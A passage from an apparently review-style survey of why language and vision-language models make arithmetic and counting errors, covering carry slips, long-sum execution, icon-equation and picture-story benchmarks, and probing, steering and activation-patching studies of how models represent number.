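Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for slips directly by having models add two numbers of up to 100 digits. For every model that didn't run code, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake made up 55.6 to 92.4 percent of errors, depending on the model. In one, the model shifted a number sideways, as if adding 5,555,550 instead of 555,555. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10, as in 11 + 19 = 20.

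If a model has the same chance p of slipping at each of these n borderline columns, its chance of a correct sum is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and 15 such columns, typical of 75-digit numbers, the formula gives 74 percent. Bie and colleagues compared its prediction of where the first error occurs with the models' actual errors. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models erred less often at the last borderline column. These models apparently applied the carrying rule in most columns and failed in scattered ones.

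*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for the borderline cases. In 48 + 51, the digits to the right of the hundreds place come to 0.99 of a hundred, just short of a carry. Suppose the network represents this value with random noise of standard deviation σ and then rounds down to get the carry. If δ is the part after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is about

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

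where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the network would wrongly carry in 48 + 51 about 42 percent of the time but almost never in 42 + 31, where the value is 0.73. On this account, the network has a rule for carrying but applies it to an estimate.

Borderline carries don't explain the errors in multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplications to answer without written steps. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose, but the errors didn't cluster around borderline carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent expected by chance. A carry that is off by one would change the parity, so few of these errors can come from off-by-one carries. The model may use a method that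 gets parity right more reliably than the exact digit, rather than long multiplication. Similar models from other families didn't show this pattern.

### Separating the plan from the calculation

Researchers can also test execution on its own by telling the model what to do at each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its trials. A solver with a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

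The error rate rose partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, later answers became less accurate, though the task on each turn was the same. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. They could also do much longer sums in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without written reasoning. If slips are independent, GPT-5 made about one slip in 10,000 steps.

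These results show that a model can have every step and still fail on a long sum, but they don't show that it could have worked out the steps itself. Liu and Ran (2026) tested this in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* by comparing two ways of answering the same word problems. The model either wrote out the solution and did the arithmetic itself, or wrote a program that a computer then ran. When it wrote a program, it only had to choose the right calculation.

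On problems with six-digit numbers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with written solutions fell from 69 to 11 percent as the number of operations rose from two to six. When it wrote programs instead, its accuracy stayed at 86 percent or higher, so it could usually find the right calculation even when it could not carry it out itself. But the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy with programs fell from 86.5 to 44.0 percent as the number of operations rose from two to four. Nearly all of its programs still ran, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong calculation.

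The gap for the larger model may be somewhat inflated. In their main experiment, Liu and Ran limited written solutions to 256 tokens and programs to 384, and six operations on six-digit numbers take many tokens to write out. However, the limit can't have affected the choice of calculation in the programs that worked.

Neural networks can also learn a procedure that hardly ever fails. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) recounts that earlier transformers with specially designed inputs added numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports networks that trained on short step-by-step records of calculations and then correctly added two 5,000-digit numbers consisting only of nines, which took about 50 million steps. They also multiplied two such numbers of 1,000 digits. They could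 not have done this by memorizing examples. Success depended on the training schedule, though, and the networks were trained on each step of the procedure, whereas the transformer tested on HINT had to discover it from final answers alone.

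## Where wrong answers arise

Because their problems were presented as text, Liu and Ran could distinguish errors in choosing a calculation from errors in carrying it out. A model can go wrong at more steps in a picture puzzle, from making out the items to writing down the answer. Some researchers look for the faulty step by testing each part of the task separately. Others study and alter a network's internal activity while it works on the whole task.

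### One equation, stage by stage

Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?*, generated pairs of equations in which rows of small icons replace the letters and their multipliers. One puzzle shows the following, with icons instead of words:

- seven apples + three bananas = 33
- one apple + ten bananas = 43

The solver has to find the value of an apple and of a banana, which takes three stages:

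1. Recognize the icons as apples (x) and bananas (y).
2. Count them. This gives 7x + 3y = 33 and x + 10y = 43.
3. Solve the equations. The second one gives x = 43 − 10y. Putting this into the first gives 301 − 67y = 33, so y = 4 and x = 3.

Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized both icons but counted six apples instead of seven and nine bananas instead of ten. It therefore worked with the equations 6x + 3y = 33 and x + 9y = 43. Its answer, x = 56/17 and y = 75/17, correctly solves those equations, so its only error was in counting.

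Choudhury and colleagues measured how often each stage fails by replacing parts of the pictures with ordinary symbols and by testing counting and recognition separately. They used 1,000 puzzles per version, with at most ten icons of a kind in each equation. The table covers six standard models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL) and two reasoning models.

| Accuracy (%) | Six standard models | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
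|---|---|---|---|
| Solve: letters and digits | 98 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| Solve: icons and digits | 64 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| Solve: repeated icons | below 12 | 36.5 | 43.1 |
| Count the icons | about 33 | 41.0 | 61.3 |
| Name the icons | above 90 (two models) | 90.1 | 91.3 |

Having to count lowered every group's score by about 50 points, far more than anything else did. The standard models counted correctly 74 percent of the time with 2 to 5 icons in an equation, but only 9 percent of the time with 16 to 20.

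The models also lost 34 points when icons replaced the letters, although they didn't need to count and the two tested on recognition, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, named over 90 percent of the icons. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this loss to the difficulty of combining two skills. But misnamed icons could account for the whole loss in those two models, because their scores with icons and digits are almost the same as their scores for naming icons.

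The stages also seem to influence each other. The counting test used one equation at a time, while a puzzle has two. If errors in the two equations were independent, o4-mini would read both correctly in about 17 percent of puzzles (0.41 × 0.41), but it solved 36.5 percent. Part of the reason may be that errors cluster in pictures with many icons. A reasoning model can also use its result to check its counts. All the puzzles have whole-number solutions, so a value like 56/17 suggests that it should count again.

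With three unknowns, the standard models' accuracy fell from 98 to 70 percent even when the equations were written in letters and digits, so the arithmetic became an obstacle too. The counting scores are probably out of date, because the best models in Jia and colleagues' 2026 tests counted far more than 20 dots.

### The same problem in words and in pictures

These puzzles show the solver an equation. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead turns 1,319 school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K into picture stories of 2 to 11 scenes, with no equation shown. In one problem, Violetta has $20 and needs crayons in five colours at $2 each, so she gets $10 back. In a picture story, the solver has to count the crayons, read the price off a sign and infer from the scenes that she buys them.

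People solved 91.15 percent of the picture stories. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 34 models, solved 59.06 percent of them, and 95.68 percent of the same problems in text. Kimi-K2.6, the best open model, scored 47.34 percent on pictures and 95.75 percent on text. GPT-5 scored 30.10 percent on pictures, but Yuan and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so this figure is weak evidence of what it can do.

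Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to poor visual understanding, because the mathematics is the same in both versions. The gap may overstate this weakness somewhat, since GSM8K has been public since 2021 and the models may have trained on the written problems. Yuan and colleagues also varied the input to find out what the models were missing.

| Input | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
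| Original text | 94.92 | 94.09 |
| Pictures | 29.57 | 21.91 |
| Only the writing in the pictures | 11.98 | 9.63 |
| Written descriptions of the scenes | 55.11 | 47.31 |

Written descriptions closed well under half of the gap, but they should have brought the models back to about 95 percent if the models' only problem were seeing what is in the pictures. Yuan and colleagues explain that a description may mention apples on a table in one scene and no apples in a later one, and the solver has to infer that somebody ate them. However, they report no human score for the descriptions, so some may lack information that the problem requires.

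When Yuan and colleagues shuffled the pictures in 219 problems that depend on the order of the scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 25.11 to 11.42 percent. GPT-4o must therefore have been connecting the scenes in some of the problems it solved.

Yuan and colleagues also sorted Gemini 3 Pro's errors by type. They attributed 42.8 percent to misreading something visible, such as how many objects there are, 53.2 percent to missing something the scenes only imply, and 4.0 percent to the mathematics. The small share for mathematics fits the high scores on text. The split between the other two is less certain, because the first round of labels came from another model, Qwen3.5-122B, which solves only about 40 percent of the picture stories itself.

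Such labels are practical diagnoses and don't prove that an error has a single cause. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) make this point for factual questions about pictures. They test whether a model recognizes, say, a building, whether it answers a question about it, and whether it does better when the question names the building. In the apples and bananas puzzle, a model that fails even with the correct multipliers has trouble with the algebra, but it may also have miscounted the icons.

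### Reading and changing internal activity

Splitting the task shows which demands lead to errors, but not what happens inside the network. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch, like each piece of text, by a list of numbers. These lists are its internal activity, and each layer updates them. Researchers use three methods to study them:

- Probing: they train a classifier to read a number from the activity, as Fu and colleagues did. The network itself doesn't change.
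- Steering: they push the activity in a chosen direction and check whether the answer changes.
- Activation patching: they copy activity from one run into another. For example, they run the model on five dots, then on three dots, and during the second run replace the activity in one layer with that from the first. If the model now answers "five", the copied activity carried what determined the answer.

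A successful probe shows that an experimenter can extract the number from the network's activity. Steering and patching test whether the network responds to a change in that activity.

### Counting stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly which numbers it had seen in text and in pictures. Its language component first learned to count how often a given letter appeared in strings of 361 characters, up to 99 times. The whole model then learned to count black stones on a Go board, which also has 361 positions. No board had more than 49 black stones, while the text training continued up to 99. The boards also held white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, which made it harder to judge the count by how full the board looked.

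The model counted stones correctly on every test board with up to 49 and on none with 50 to 99. It counted letters in text correctly every time up to 99, so it could give answers above 49 when the input was text.

Pang and colleagues then trained a probe f to detect whether a single position on the board holds a black stone (1) or not (0), using boards with up to 49 stones. They define the hidden number as the sum of its outputs over the whole board:

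N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here z₁ is the activity for the first position, z₂ for the second, and so on. For a board with 75 black stones, a perfect probe outputs 1 at 75 positions and 0 at the other 286, so N = 75. The hidden number matched the true number on boards with up to 120 stones. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the stones correctly and represents their quantity, but fails to connect that quantity to a number symbol.

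The experimenters get the hidden number by adding up the probe's outputs, so it supports only the claim that the model sees the stones, not that it has a total. Each output concerns one position, and since every stone fills exactly one patch, the probe only has to tell black from other colours. The same method would work on the raw pixels.

Pang and colleagues also report that probes trained on examples with at most 49 stones were 100 percent accurate in every layer on examples with 50 to 99. A classifier with only the labels 0 to 49 can't output 75, so these probes, too, must have been detecting single stones.

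Hiding stones gives better evidence of how the model arrives at its answers. When Pang and colleagues kept the language component from using the patches of one, two or three black stones, the answer fell by exactly that number in almost every case. With five hidden stones, the answer fell by five in about three quarters of cases. Within the training range, each stone adds one to the answer, much as the third test of a number concept requires.

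The best evidence that the model has some sense of the total on larger boards comes from a comparison task. The model had to judge whether a board had as many stones as a string had letters. It had again trained on boards with at most 49 stones. Its accuracy stayed above 70 percent over much of the range from 50 to 99, where chance is 50 percent, and dropped to chance from 100 on. Some part of its activity must therefore have varied with the number of stones beyond the training range. That activity need not have represented an exact total, because Pang and colleagues don't specify how far apart the unequal pairs were, and a rough estimate is enough to tell 60 stones from 85 letters.

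The wrong answers suggest why exact accuracy fell to zero. They were mostly 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or no number at all. The model writes numbers digit by digit, and every two-digit answer in its picture training began with 1, 2, 3 or 4, so no picture had called for a 7 in the tens place. Shintani's addition networks, which had only ever needed a 0 or a 1 in the hundreds place, failed in a similar way. To test this explanation, one could train a model on boards with up to 99 stones but leave out scattered numbers such as 57 and 75. Training would then cover every digit in both places, and a model that still failed on the omitted numbers would have a deeper problem than unfamiliar digits.

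Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which they tested on boards of 6 by 6 positions with up to 20 black stones. It counted letters far better than stones. Its accuracy on stones began to drop sharply above five and was close to zero at 15, although the hidden number was off by less than 0.1 on average. When it miscounted letters, it was often off by exactly one, but its errors with stones varied widely. This suggests that it followed a procedure to count letters but estimated the number of stones.

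The researchers infer that more data alone won't solve the problem and that models need a design that forces text and pictures to share one representation of number. One large model is a narrow basis for that conclusion, as they partly acknowledge. The same model did much better on SITUATE's rooms with up to 15 objects, so the boards themselves must cause some of its errors.

### Steering towards the true number

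In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the whole number at once instead of adding up separate detections. The probes used the model's activity at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. The study covered four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the pictures contained one to nine shapes. One kind of probe learned to predict the true number, another the model's answer, and a third whether that answer was wrong.

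Most of the probe designs scored above 80 percent on both the true number and the model's answer, and nearly 100 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes for the true number reached their best scores in earlier layers than the probes for the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this to mean that models often encode the right number and then fail to express it. However, all the shapes had a fixed size, so a probe could have used the total area they covered rather than their number. Fu and colleagues' probes could have done the same.

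They then used steering to test whether the activity that the probes detected affects the answer. Suppose a picture has seven shapes and the model answers six. The probe has a set of weights for each number, and the difference between the weights for 7 and those for 6 gives a direction that leads away from six and towards seven. The steered activity is

x + α · RMS(x) · (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

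where x is the original activity, w_true and w_answer are the weights for the true number and for the model's answer, RMS(x) is the typical size of the values in x, and α sets the strength of the push. Dividing by the length of the difference ensures that only its direction matters.

El-Shangiti and colleagues tried this on the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. At the best strength, accuracy rose from about 27 to about 46 percent on pictures with varied colours and shapes, and it rose by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Random pushes of the same size didn't help, so the direction mattered.

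But the formula contains the true number. When the answer should be seven, the experimenters push the model towards seven, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model had the right number to begin with. Pushing towards a randomly chosen wrong number would be a better control than pushing in a random direction. If the model then gave that wrong number just as readily, the experiment would show only that this direction controls which number the model gives. The effect was also limited, since more than half of the answers remained wrong even with the right answer built into the push.

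El-Shangiti and colleagues use their probes in a practical correction method that doesn't need the true number. When the error probe flags an answer, the model is told that this answer is definitely wrong and tries again. Across all models and sets of pictures, this raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and 15.6 at most. The table compares this method with sending the same message after every answer.

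| Model and pictures | First answer (%) | Retry always (%) | Retry if flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, varied colours and shapes | 34.62 | 50.85 | 50.21 |
| InternVL2-1B, varied colours and shapes | 26.50 | 23.50 | 31.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour, varied shapes | 66.95 | 77.49 | 77.49 |

In the top row, which shows the largest gain, retrying every question worked slightly better than retrying only those the probe selected, so the probe's only benefit was fewer retries. The probe was more useful for InternVL2-1B, which often changed correct answers to wrong ones when it retried every question.

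It is less clear that the retries bring out a number the model already had. Once a model learns that its answer is wrong, a random guess among the eight remaining numbers would be right 12.5 percent of the time. On the pictures with varied colours and shapes, InternVL2-1B corrected only about 9 percent of the errors that the probe caught. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25 and 61 percent, depending on the pictures and the type of probe. That is well above random guessing, but if most of its first answers were off by one, choosing a neighbouring number at random would fix about half of those.

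The error probes may be detecting crowded pictures rather than errors. Models make more mistakes on pictures with many objects, so a probe that detects crowding can predict mistakes fairly well. El-Shangiti and colleagues consider this the likely explanation for the high scores of error probes they trained on the image component.

### From the picture to the answer

Patching can trace a number through a model without a probe. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, used it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. They made 100 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of black dots, such as three and five, but otherwise share a layout. One layer at a time, they copied part of the activity from the run on the first picture into the run on the second, and recorded how often the answer switched to the first picture's number.

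Copying the activity for the image patches reliably switched the answer up to about layer 15, then had less and less effect. After that, the activity at the last token of the prompt, which marks the start of the model's reply, became decisive, and its influence peaked at layer 23. The information that determines the answer therefore moves from the image patches to this last token, mainly in layers 15 to 22. Copying the activity for the question itself had almost no effect.

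Che and colleagues also translated the activity at that last position into words, layer by layer. The right number first appeared among the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26 and became the most likely word in the last two layers. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same transfer from image to answer. In the older LLaVA-1.5, the image patches also lost their influence, but the last position of the prompt did not replace them.

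*Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a similar change between layers in several models, though the layer varies. The change was generally sharper and depended less on the number of objects in models that had learned to point to each object before giving the total. Counting the points with a program was even more accurate, which is consistent with some errors arising after the model has located the objects.

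Patching should change the answer in the early layers, because replacing the activity for all image patches there amounts to replacing the picture. The point where the effect ends is more informative, but it doesn't show what information the model passes on. Five dots contain more ink than three, so the copied activity could represent the amount of ink, which the model later converts into a number. A useful control would be to copy activity between pictures with the same number of dots but different dot sizes, since the answer should then stay the same.

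This kind of patching also traces how a number normally reaches the answer, rather than where a wrong number comes from. To find the source of an error, one could take two pictures of seven dots, one that the model counts correctly and one that it miscounts, and copy activity from the correct run into the other at each layer in turn. By the layer where this no longer corrects the answer, the error would already have spread to activity that was not replaced.

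Che and colleagues plotted the model's activity for different numbers of dots and found that one to four formed separate clusters, while larger numbers increasingly overlapped. This suggests that errors on larger sets arise because the model starts to lose the exact number before it writes its answer, contrary to Pang and colleagues' account. However, the plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two, so numbers that overlap on it may still be distinct in the full activity.

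### Training guided by the analysis

If Che and colleagues have found the parts of the model that matter for counting, changing those parts should improve its counting. They first used patching to test all 784 attention heads, which move information between image patches and words, and found 43 that clearly influenced the answer. They then trained the model on 8,000 generated pictures of one to ten black dots or coloured polygons. The training also rewarded selected layers for attending to the objects, and a further adjustment made the attention of important heads more focused.

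Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.48 to 84.83 percent on generated pictures that look like photographs and from 58.79 to 64.15 percent on PixMo-Count, an average gain of 8.36 points on kinds of pictures that were not in the training. Ordinary training alone produced a little over half of this gain. The two changes based on the analysis produced the rest, so the analysis was of some practical use.

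The training also helped with larger numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B trained on at most ten dots, yet its accuracy rose from 35.00 to 48.16 percent for 11 to 20 dots and from 10.42 to 18.27 percent for 21 to 30. Pang and colleagues' small model failed on every board outside its training range. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-VL-8B, unlike the small model, had already learned from other data to answer questions about pictures with larger numbers.

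After Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count, its scores on three general tests of visual reasoning rose by 1.54 points on average. As a control, they trained the same model to name colours and shapes, and its scores on those tests fell by 0.3 points. This is some evidence that practice in counting helps with other tasks, although the gain is small and the control used fewer pictures and adjusted the model in a more limited way.

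### Present, used or understood

Che and colleagues warn that even near-perfect probe accuracy can mean very little. On simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can identify the number with more than 99 percent accuracy before the model has processed the picture. As with Fu and colleagues' probes, the picture's overall colour may be enough to predict the number. A probe can show that information about number is present, but this is evidence of the network's own processing only if the probe is more accurate on the network's activity than on the raw picture.

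A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Che and colleagues showed this by decoding each of the 784 heads in two ways. When they trained a separate decoder for every head, the decoded word matched the model's answer 40.5 percent of the time on average, and heads in half of the layers seemed to hold the answer. When they instead followed the path from each head's output to the rest of the model, the average fell to 15.7 percent and only a few heads stood out. The separate decoders had extracted any information they could, including information that the model doesn't pass on in that form.

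Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention, and the evidence is most convincing when the experimenter can predict the exact change in the answer. If hiding three stones lowers the answer by three, the model must be using those stones to produce its answer. Jia and colleagues applied the same logic outside the network by secretly removing a mark. Steering the network towards the true number is weaker evidence because the experimenter supplies the information. Raising attention to the counted parts, as in CounterCount, can show that attention matters but not what the model does with it.

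None of these methods shows by itself that a model understands number. The fourth test of a number concept requires sets, digits and words to lead to the same quantity, so a model that passes should have an internal representation of quantity that all three share. Pang and colleagues argue that their small model lacks one, because the attention heads it needed for counting stones and for counting letters did not overlap in 73.58 percent of cases. But the model's language component has only four heads. If each task needed one head, picked at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75 percent of the time. Without knowing how many heads each task needed, the figure is weak evidence of separate systems.

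Patching between text and pictures would be a more direct test. An experimenter could record a model's activity while it counts seven letters, then copy that activity into a run where it counts five dots in a picture. If the model then answered "seven", the activity would represent either the quantity or just the word "seven" in both cases. To tell which, the experimenter could ask how many dots there would be with one more, or whether there are more than six. The model should answer "eight" and "yes" if the quantity was copied, but "seven" to both questions if only the word was.
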